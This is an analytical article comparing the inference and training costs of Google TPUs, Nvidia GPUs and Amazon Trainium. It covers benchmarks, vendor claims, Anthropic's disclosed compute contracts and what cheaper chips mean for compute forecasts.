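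Software updates also change these rankings quickly. In the September test, a fix to how Ironwood's software tracked active requests raised throughput from 2,328 to 2,516 tokens per second per chip with 64 requests running. Google's engineers tuned the Qwen3.5 setup specifically for InferenceX, which added 13% with four requests running. A customer with a different model would have to repeat some of that work. RadixArk and Inferact, which submitted the Muse Spark Open and Kimi K3 results, are working with Google on TPU software, so they have a stake in good results.

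### Why the shape of the model matters

A TPU multiplies matrices on a grid of 256 by 256 arithmetic cells. If a matrix is narrower than the grid, the compiler fills the empty cells with zeros, and multiplying those zeros takes as long as useful work.

The problem is worst in attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the ones before it. Attention runs in parallel pieces called heads, each with a fixed dimension. Llama 3 8B uses a head dimension of 128, so its attention multiplications can use at most 50% of the grid. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss uses 64, which lowers the limit to 25%. GPUs multiply matrices in much smaller blocks, and according to Ibarra and colleagues, a head dimension of 64 barely reduces their efficiency.

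The limit applies only to attention, so the effect on the total cost is smaller. Suppose the attention multiplications would take 20% of the running time on a full grid. A head dimension of 128 doubles their time and raises the cost per token by 20%, while a dimension of 64 quadruples their time and raises the cost by 60%. The penalty is probably largest when the chip processes prompts, because during generation it spends most of its time waiting for memory and many of the cells would be idle anyway.

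For some models, padding also wasted half the space in Ironwood's KV cache until engineers rearranged the data. The change doubled the usable space and raised throughput by 16.5% with 128 requests running.

Ibarra and colleagues argue that Google should start with models that fit the grid well, because those take weeks to prepare while others need new low-level code. That makes sense for Google, but the first published results will probably make Ironwood look better than it would on an open model picked at random. Ironwood was still competitive on Muse Spark Open, whose design was tailored to GPUs, which is some evidence against a large bias. A lab that trains its own models can avoid much of the problem by choosing dimensions that fill the grid.

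### The test in which TPUs cost five times as much

In late 2025, however, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis found that Google's TPU v6e cost almost five times as much per token as Nvidia's H100. According to Aigazine, it ran Llama 3.3 70B at 30 tokens per second per request and divided rental prices by the measured throughput. A million tokens cost $5.13 on the TPU v6e, $2.24 on AMD's MI300X and $1.06 on the H100.

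Patel and colleagues objected that the test used vLLM, a popular open-source serving program whose TPU version was only a couple of months old. They said Google and Anthropic run their own, better software. They also objected that Artificial Analysis had used the undiscounted list price of $2.70 per chip-hour.

Price alone can't explain the result. To match the H100's $1.06, the v6e would have to cost about $0.56 an hour, 79% below its list price. At half the list price, it would still cost 2.4 times as much per token, and the rest of the gap would have to come from software or the chip itself. Ironwood's later results make the software explanation more plausible, but Ironwood is a newer chip with far more memory, so its results don't show whether software explains the v6e's gap.

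Trelis' *TPU vs GPU* found a similar gap with vLLM. With eight requests running at once, a million tokens cost $2.85 on the v6e and $0.57 on Nvidia's H200. The test used eight TPUs, at $21.60 an hour together, and a single H200 at $3.99. Each request ran only slightly faster on the TPUs, so most of the gap reflects the cost of renting eight chips. The v6e has two stacks of memory and the H200 has six, so a large model needs more TPUs to fit. Eight requests probably used little of the extra chips' computing capacity.

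Both tests are a fair guide to costs for a small customer who pays list price and uses standard software, at least in its 2025 versions, but they are poor evidence about Google's or Anthropic's costs.

### Vera Rubin, TPU 8i and Trainium3

The Blackwell chips in these comparisons are no longer Nvidia's newest. In July 2026, Ibarra and colleagues reported that Vera Rubin NVL72 delivered about five times the performance per dollar of GB200 NVL72 on DeepSeek R1, an older open-weight model. The data came from CoreWeave's tests of a pre-production rack, and SemiAnalysis had not verified the results.

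The fivefold figure applies only at very high speeds. Against a GB200 with July 2026 software, Vera Rubin was about 1.5 times cheaper per token at up to 100 tokens per second per user, and three times cheaper at 200 to 250. In the detailed results, the fivefold gap is against the GB300 at 300 tokens per second, which the GB300 could barely reach and the GB200 couldn't. At ordinary speeds, Vera Rubin's lead over Blackwell was similar to Ironwood's best result in September, although the two tests used different models and number formats.

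Nvidia's own claims are much larger. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Vera Rubin's token costs are 35 times lower than the GB300's on coding-agent work. SemiAnalysis puts Vera Rubin's hourly cost 51% above the GB300's, so a Vera Rubin GPU would have to produce about 53 times as many tokens per hour for its tokens to be 35 times cheaper. A ratio that large probably comes from comparing the two at a speed the GB300 can barely reach, as in the CoreWeave data. NVIDIA (2026) also reports that Vera Rubin leads in agentic inference on MLPerf Endpoints v1.0, an industry benchmark, which supports the claim that the system is fast but doesn't confirm the cost ratio.

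Google's TPU 8i is designed for inference. It has native FP4 arithmetic and three times the on-chip memory of the previous generation. In a group of roughly 1,000 chips, a new network layout cuts the longest path between chips from about 16 steps to 7. Google Cloud claims 80% better inference performance per dollar than the previous generation. If that applied to the September test, the cost at 100 tokens per second per user would fall from $0.181 to about $0.10 per million tokens.

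No one seems to have independently measured the TPU 8i's cost per token yet. SemiAnalysis plans to compare the chip with Nvidia's in FP4. Google has announced another version, the TPU 8i Max (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*).

*AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026), a third-party report published on November 27, reported that Trainium3 delivered more performance per dollar on AgentX than every other accelerator except Vera Rubin, at every speed compared. Trainium3's main weakness was the long wait for the first token.

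The result fits the argument that Amazon's chips are strongest on memory bandwidth. Chen and colleagues found that Trainium3 can reach its peak bandwidth even when reading small pieces of data, which Nvidia's GPUs can't do. Trainium3 has 61% of the GB200's bandwidth, so for work limited purely by bandwidth, it must cost less than about $1.12 an hour to beat a GB200 at $1.84. Either SemiAnalysis puts Trainium3's cost below that, or the chip makes better use of its bandwidth than the GB200 does.

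Two things limit what an outside lab can conclude from the ranking. Amazon rents out Trainium instead of selling it, so the lab's cost depends on AWS's rental price as well as the cost of ownership. AWS engineers, including Trainium's chief architect, also helped validate the experiments on Trainium hardware, which makes technical mistakes less likely but means the work was not fully independent of Amazon.

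Trainium2 had no result on InferenceX as of late November, and no other independent measurement of its cost per token appears to be public, so the case for it still depends on specifications and modelled costs. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index for Epoch AI that counts memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP rates. The index is a better basis for comparing inference chips than peak FLOPs alone, but only a test on a real model would show how well Trainium2's software uses the hardware.

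## What companies claim and pay, and what it means for frontier budgets

### The sellers' claims

In April 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, rejected the idea that TPUs and Trainium save money. In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Jensen Huang*, he said Nvidia's platform offered "the best performance per TCO in the world, bar none". He challenged Amazon to demonstrate the 40% advantage "they claim all the time" and complained that neither Google nor Amazon would submit its chips to InferenceX, then called InferenceMAX.

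Ironwood and Trainium3 have since appeared there and beaten Blackwell systems on some models. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports that Trainium3 delivered up to 2.28 times the GB300's performance per dollar. Vera Rubin still finished ahead of Trainium3, so Huang's claim may hold for Nvidia's newest system, but it looks doubtful for the systems customers could buy in April.

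Dwarkesh Patel put the usual argument to Huang that a rival chip doesn't have to match Nvidia's, because buyers are paying Nvidia a 70% margin. Huang replied that suppliers of custom chips earn 65% margins, so buyers would save little on margin by switching.

Broadcom earns its high margin on the TPU silicon, while Nvidia earns its margin on nearly the whole system. Suppose a system's parts cost $30, including $18 for the accelerators. Nvidia would sell the system for $100 at a 70% margin. If Broadcom earned 65% on the whole system, it would sell for $86. But if Broadcom earns 65% on the accelerators alone and other suppliers earn 10% on the rest, the buyer pays $51 for the accelerators and $13 for the other parts. The total is about $65, a saving of 35% compared with Nvidia's price. At Nvidia's reported margin of about 75%, the saving is 46%. Google's own design costs reduce both savings.

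The 40% that Huang mocked is the top of a range that Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy gave for Trainium2 in 2025, according to The Next Platform's *AWS "Bullish" On Homegrown Trainium AI Accelerators*. Amazon has since settled on about 30% for that chip. The table compares the companies' claims.

| Company | Claim | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Best performance per TCO | Every platform, with no figure |
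| Nvidia | Token costs 35 times lower on Vera Rubin | Its own GB300 |
| Amazon, 2025 | 30–40% better price-performance for Trainium2 | "Other options out there" |
| Amazon, 2026 | About 30% better for Trainium2 | "Comparable GPUs" |
| Amazon, 2026 | 30–40% better for Trainium3 | Trainium2 |
| Google | 80% better inference performance per dollar for TPU 8i | Its previous TPU |

The companies don't name a competitor's product in any of these claims. "30% better price-performance" most naturally means 1.3 times the work per dollar, which cuts the cost of a given job by 23%. Multiplying Amazon's two 2026 claims implies that Trainium3 does 1.69 to 1.82 times as much work per dollar as the "comparable GPUs", which would cut the cost by 41% to 45%. But Amazon considered those GPUs, probably Hopper chips, comparable with Trainium2, and a customer today would compare Trainium3 with Blackwell or Vera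 Rubin.

Amazon also expects Trainium to save it tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending at scale and to add several percentage points to its operating margin on inference, according to Converge Digest. That margin gain is modest compared with what the price-performance claim implies. If compute costs half of an inference service's revenue, a 23% saving on compute would add 11 or 12 points to its margin. If the gain is only three to five points, either Amazon passes most of the saving on to customers or the saving is smaller than advertised.

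Amazon still buys Nvidia hardware in huge quantities. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said in December that it had built the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). Huang attributes this to outside customers, who he says use most of the Nvidia GPUs at AWS, and many of whom built their software on Nvidia's. A lower price per chip-hour is worth little to a customer who would first have to rewrite that software.

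### Anthropic's contracts

The growth in TPUs and Trainium comes from several companies, though Huang attributed all of it to Anthropic, which he called "a unique instance, not a trend". Google trains Gemini on TPUs, and Amazon names OpenAI and Uber as Trainium customers and reports over $225 billion in revenue commitments for the chip. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon is $110 billion, about half of that total even if all of it goes to Trainium. Still, Anthropic uses all three companies' chips at scale, so its contracts are the best evidence of what a customer with a real choice does.

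Patel and colleagues estimate that Anthropic pays about $10 billion for the 400,000 Ironwood chips it buys outright. That is $25,000 each, or 57 cents an hour over five years, before interest, power, buildings and staff. They also produced the $1.60 an hour figure for the 600,000 rented chips, so its match with their $42 billion estimate for that part of the deal doesn't confirm the price.

Anthropic published the prospectus for its planned share sale in October 2026. It blacked out the price per chip pod in the attached contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*), so outsiders can't check the $1.60 against them. It did disclose its commitments by supplier, and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) gives the fullest account. The Google minimum below is the higher figure from the amended prospectus, reported in *Anthropic's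 IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | To July 2033 | Owed regardless of use |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | To April 2036 | Owed regardless of use |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | Owed regardless of use, if delivered |
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Equipment leases |
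| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google and others | $125–150 billion | Delivery 2028–2031 | More TPU capacity; amount depends on delivery |

The Google, Amazon and Broadcom commitments in the first four rows total about $392 billion. That is almost twice the roughly $206 billion in capacity deals that run on Nvidia GPUs, according to Rijo's *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (2026). Some of the Google and Amazon money may pay for other hardware and services, but Anthropic has clearly committed most of its long-term compute spending to TPUs and Trainium.

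Anthropic is also renting Nvidia GPUs from SpaceXAI. This capacity will cost about $3.1 billion a month once complete, which Anthropic expects in December. Its entire compute bill for the second quarter of 2026 was $5.6 billion, or less than $1.9 billion a month, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Price per FLOP is therefore unlikely to be Anthropic's only concern. It probably took the capacity because SpaceXAI could deliver it within months.

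The contract terms also affect the comparison, because Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon any shortfall below the minimum but can leave the SpaceXAI deals at short notice after the first few months. If it used only 80% of the TPU hours it had committed to, each hour it used would cost $2.00 instead of $1.60.

Financing also raises the cost of chips. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of rent on leased chips (separate from the $42 billion Google rental). The notes carry 9% interest, and Rijo found that the rate rises to 13% if Anthropic issues them while in breach of the agreement. Financing a $25,000 chip at 9% over five years raises its hardware cost from 57 to 73 cents an hour.

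The leases allow a rough check on equipment prices. Forlini puts the payments over five years at $125.2 billion without interest. The table's figure of $161.2 billion is $36 billion higher, which is about what 9% interest would add, so the two figures probably describe the same leases. Broadcom is to supply Anthropic with about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, on top of 1 gigawatt in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*. If the leases cover between 3.5 and 4.5 gigawatts, the equipment costs $28 billion to $36 billion per gigawatt, or 11% to 30% less than the $40 billion Huang gave for Vera Rubin. This is weak evidence because the leases may cover a different amount of capacity, but it suggests that an outside buyer saves much less on equipment than Google does.

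### Other reasons to buy

When Anthropic announced the TPU expansion in October 2025, its finance chief said the company needed the capacity to meet "exponentially growing demand". In April 2026 Anthropic said that using several kinds of chip also lets it run each workload on the hardware that suits it best and makes its service more resilient. Having three suppliers also gives it more bargaining power.

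Huang's explanation is that Google and Amazon invested in Anthropic early, and Anthropic used their compute in return. He called Nvidia's failure to do the same a mistake. According to Zinner, Google bought about $10 billion of preferred shares under a March 2026 agreement and offers up to $20 billion more. Amazon bought about $5 billion and offers up to $15 billion more. Amazon releases the additional money as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity, which gives Anthropic a direct incentive to use AWS.

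But the $50 billion is only 22% of the $231 billion that Anthropic must spend with the two companies, and Anthropic must raise the rest elsewhere. Nvidia has also agreed to invest up to $10 billion, so supplier financing is no longer limited to the custom chips. Such financing may explain why Anthropic started using TPUs and Trainium, but it doesn't explain well why Anthropic keeps ordering more after years of using them.

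Anthropic runs production inference and reinforcement learning on Trainium2 and Trainium3, according to Chen and Patel (2026) in *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*. They also found Trainium's software far less mature than Nvidia's, and say the chip has historically suited inference better than research, where model designs change quickly.

Anthropic knows its own costs and has ordered these chips repeatedly, which is good evidence that they are competitive for its work. The orders are little evidence of how much it saves, and other labs may not save the same amount. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel argues that OpenAI's sparser models and Anthropic's denser ones suit different hardware.

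### Did OpenAI get 30% off?

Patel and colleagues say OpenAI saved 30% on its Nvidia fleet, but that figure depends on counting Nvidia's investment in OpenAI as a discount. By their account, the threat of TPUs forced Nvidia to offer its largest customers something, and it invested in them instead of cutting prices because lower prices would have reduced its gross margin and frightened investors. Dwarkesh Patel cited reports of an Nvidia investment in OpenAI of up to $30 billion.

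Such an investment is easy to present as a discount. If Nvidia invested $10 billion for every $35 billion of equipment that a lab bought, the lab would pay only $25 billion net, or 29% less. But it would also have given up shares, and the calculation has to include them:

**True discount = (cash invested − fair value of the shares) ÷ equipment price**

There is no discount if the shares are worth the $10 billion Nvidia pays for them. The discount is 6% if they are worth $8 billion, and it reaches 29% only if they are worthless.

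Shares in the leading labs have proved valuable, so in hindsight the labs gave up a lot in exchange for their suppliers' money. Amazon, for example, booked a $16.8 billion gain on its Anthropic stake in the first quarter of 2026, according to Rijo.

The labs do benefit from getting the money. Huang says they needed more than any venture capital firm would provide. The money can determine how many GPUs a lab can buy, but it doesn't make each one cheaper. OpenAI may also have won real concessions, such as better payment terms. Without evidence of those, a cost estimate should use something close to the full price. Assuming the 30% discount that would bring a GB200 down to Anthropic's TPU price is probably much too generous.

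### The cost of a 10^27 FLOP training run

The following illustrative example assumes 16-bit arithmetic, with a peak of 2.5 PFLOP per second for the GB300 and 2.31 for Ironwood, which is half Ironwood's 8-bit rate. It uses the 2025 hourly cost estimates of $2.71 for the GB300 and $1.60 for Ironwood. Multiplying each system's cost per effective FLOP by 10^27 gives the cost of the run.

| System | MFU | Chip-hours | Cost | Days on 100,000 chips |
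|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 30% | 370 million | $1.00 billion | 154 |
| Ironwood, rented | 30% | 401 million | $0.64 billion | 167 |
| Ironwood, rented | 40% | 301 million | $0.48 billion | 125 |

Training in 8-bit formats at the same MFU would halve every cost and leave the ratios unchanged. The gap is smaller in SemiAnalysis's 2026 estimates for chip owners. At 30% MFU, the run would cost $0.69 billion on GB200s at $1.86 an hour and $0.49 billion on purchased Ironwoods at $1.21 an hour, or 29% less.

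Trainium3 does worse on this job. EconoTimes puts its total cost at $1.05 per chip, presumably per hour. Even at the 60% MFU that AWS claims for hand-tuned software, a 16-bit run would cost $0.73 billion, slightly more than on the GB200. In 8-bit, Trainium3 would need an MFU of about 34% to match the cost of a GB200 at 30%.

A single run is a small part of a frontier lab's compute budget. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, less than a third of which went on serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Saving $0.36 billion to $0.52 billion on one run would equal 4% to 6% of that bill.

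Savings across the whole fleet matter much more. If Anthropic had spent all $8.9 billion on compute that cost 36% less than Nvidia's, the same work on Nvidia hardware would have cost $13.9 billion. The $5 billion difference is almost a third of Anthropic's revenue for the period. The actual saving was smaller because Anthropic also runs Nvidia GPUs.

### What a saving does to compute forecasts

Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a lab that gets twice as much compute for its money moves ahead by:

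**12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 5 = 5.2 months**

The table repeats the calculation for other savings, and for a slower growth rate in case the trend weakens.

| Saving | Compute per dollar | Months gained at 5× a year | Months gained at 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 1.41× | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 36% | 1.56× | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| 50% | 2.00× | 5.2 | 9.1 |
| 62% | 2.63× | 7.2 | 12.7 |

The lab gains those months once. After that, its compute grows at the same rate as before, unless the cost gap keeps widening. If the cost per FLOP fell 10% a year faster on TPUs than on Nvidia's chips, fivefold annual growth would become about 5.6-fold. There is little sign so far that the gap is widening. SemiAnalysis's estimate of the gap between Ironwood and the GB200 barely changed between 2025 and 2026, and Nvidia and its rivals have tended to overtake each other with new chips.

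Forecasters should also avoid counting the saving twice. Google has trained every Gemini model on TPUs, and Anthropic has used them for Claude, so the historical trend already includes part of the saving. Only a lab that switches in the future, or moves more of its work to cheaper chips, would save more than the trend already reflects.

Estimating compute from spending also requires choosing a price. Epoch AI's supplier-cost prices for TPUs are reasonable for a Gemini model but too low for a Claude model trained on rented TPUs. At 30% MFU, the 10^27 FLOP run costs $0.41 billion at Google's internal $1.03 an hour, $0.64 billion at Anthropic's estimated rental price and $1.00 billion on GB300s. A forecaster who knew only that a lab had spent $1 billion could therefore be wrong about its compute by a factor of 2.4.

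A lower price adds compute only if there are more chips to buy. Dwarkesh Patel cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that AI would take 60% of the capacity of N3, one of TSMC's most advanced manufacturing processes, in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Google, Amazon and Nvidia all depend on TSMC and the same few memory makers, so moving an order from GPUs to TPUs mostly changes which chips those suppliers make. Huang argues that no such bottleneck lasts more than two or three years. Even if he is right, that is long enough to matter for a forecast in which compute grows fivefold a year, or 25-fold in two years.

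Huang worries more about energy. Patel and colleagues identify power as Google's main bottleneck and say Google can take up to three years to sign a contract with a new data center supplier. At a site with a fixed power supply, cheaper chips save money, but the amount of compute depends on how much useful work the chips do per watt.

Scarcity also affects who keeps the saving. Amazon describes Trainium2 as largely sold out and Trainium3 as nearly fully subscribed, so it has little reason to cut prices. By SemiAnalysis's 2025 estimates, an Ironwood chip costs Google $1.43 an hour less than a GB300 costs its user. At its contract price of $1.60 an hour, Anthropic keeps $1.11 of that difference and Google keeps 32 cents. A customer without Anthropic's bargaining power may do worse, because at equal MFU Google could charge about $2.50 an hour before the GB300 became cheaper per FLOP.
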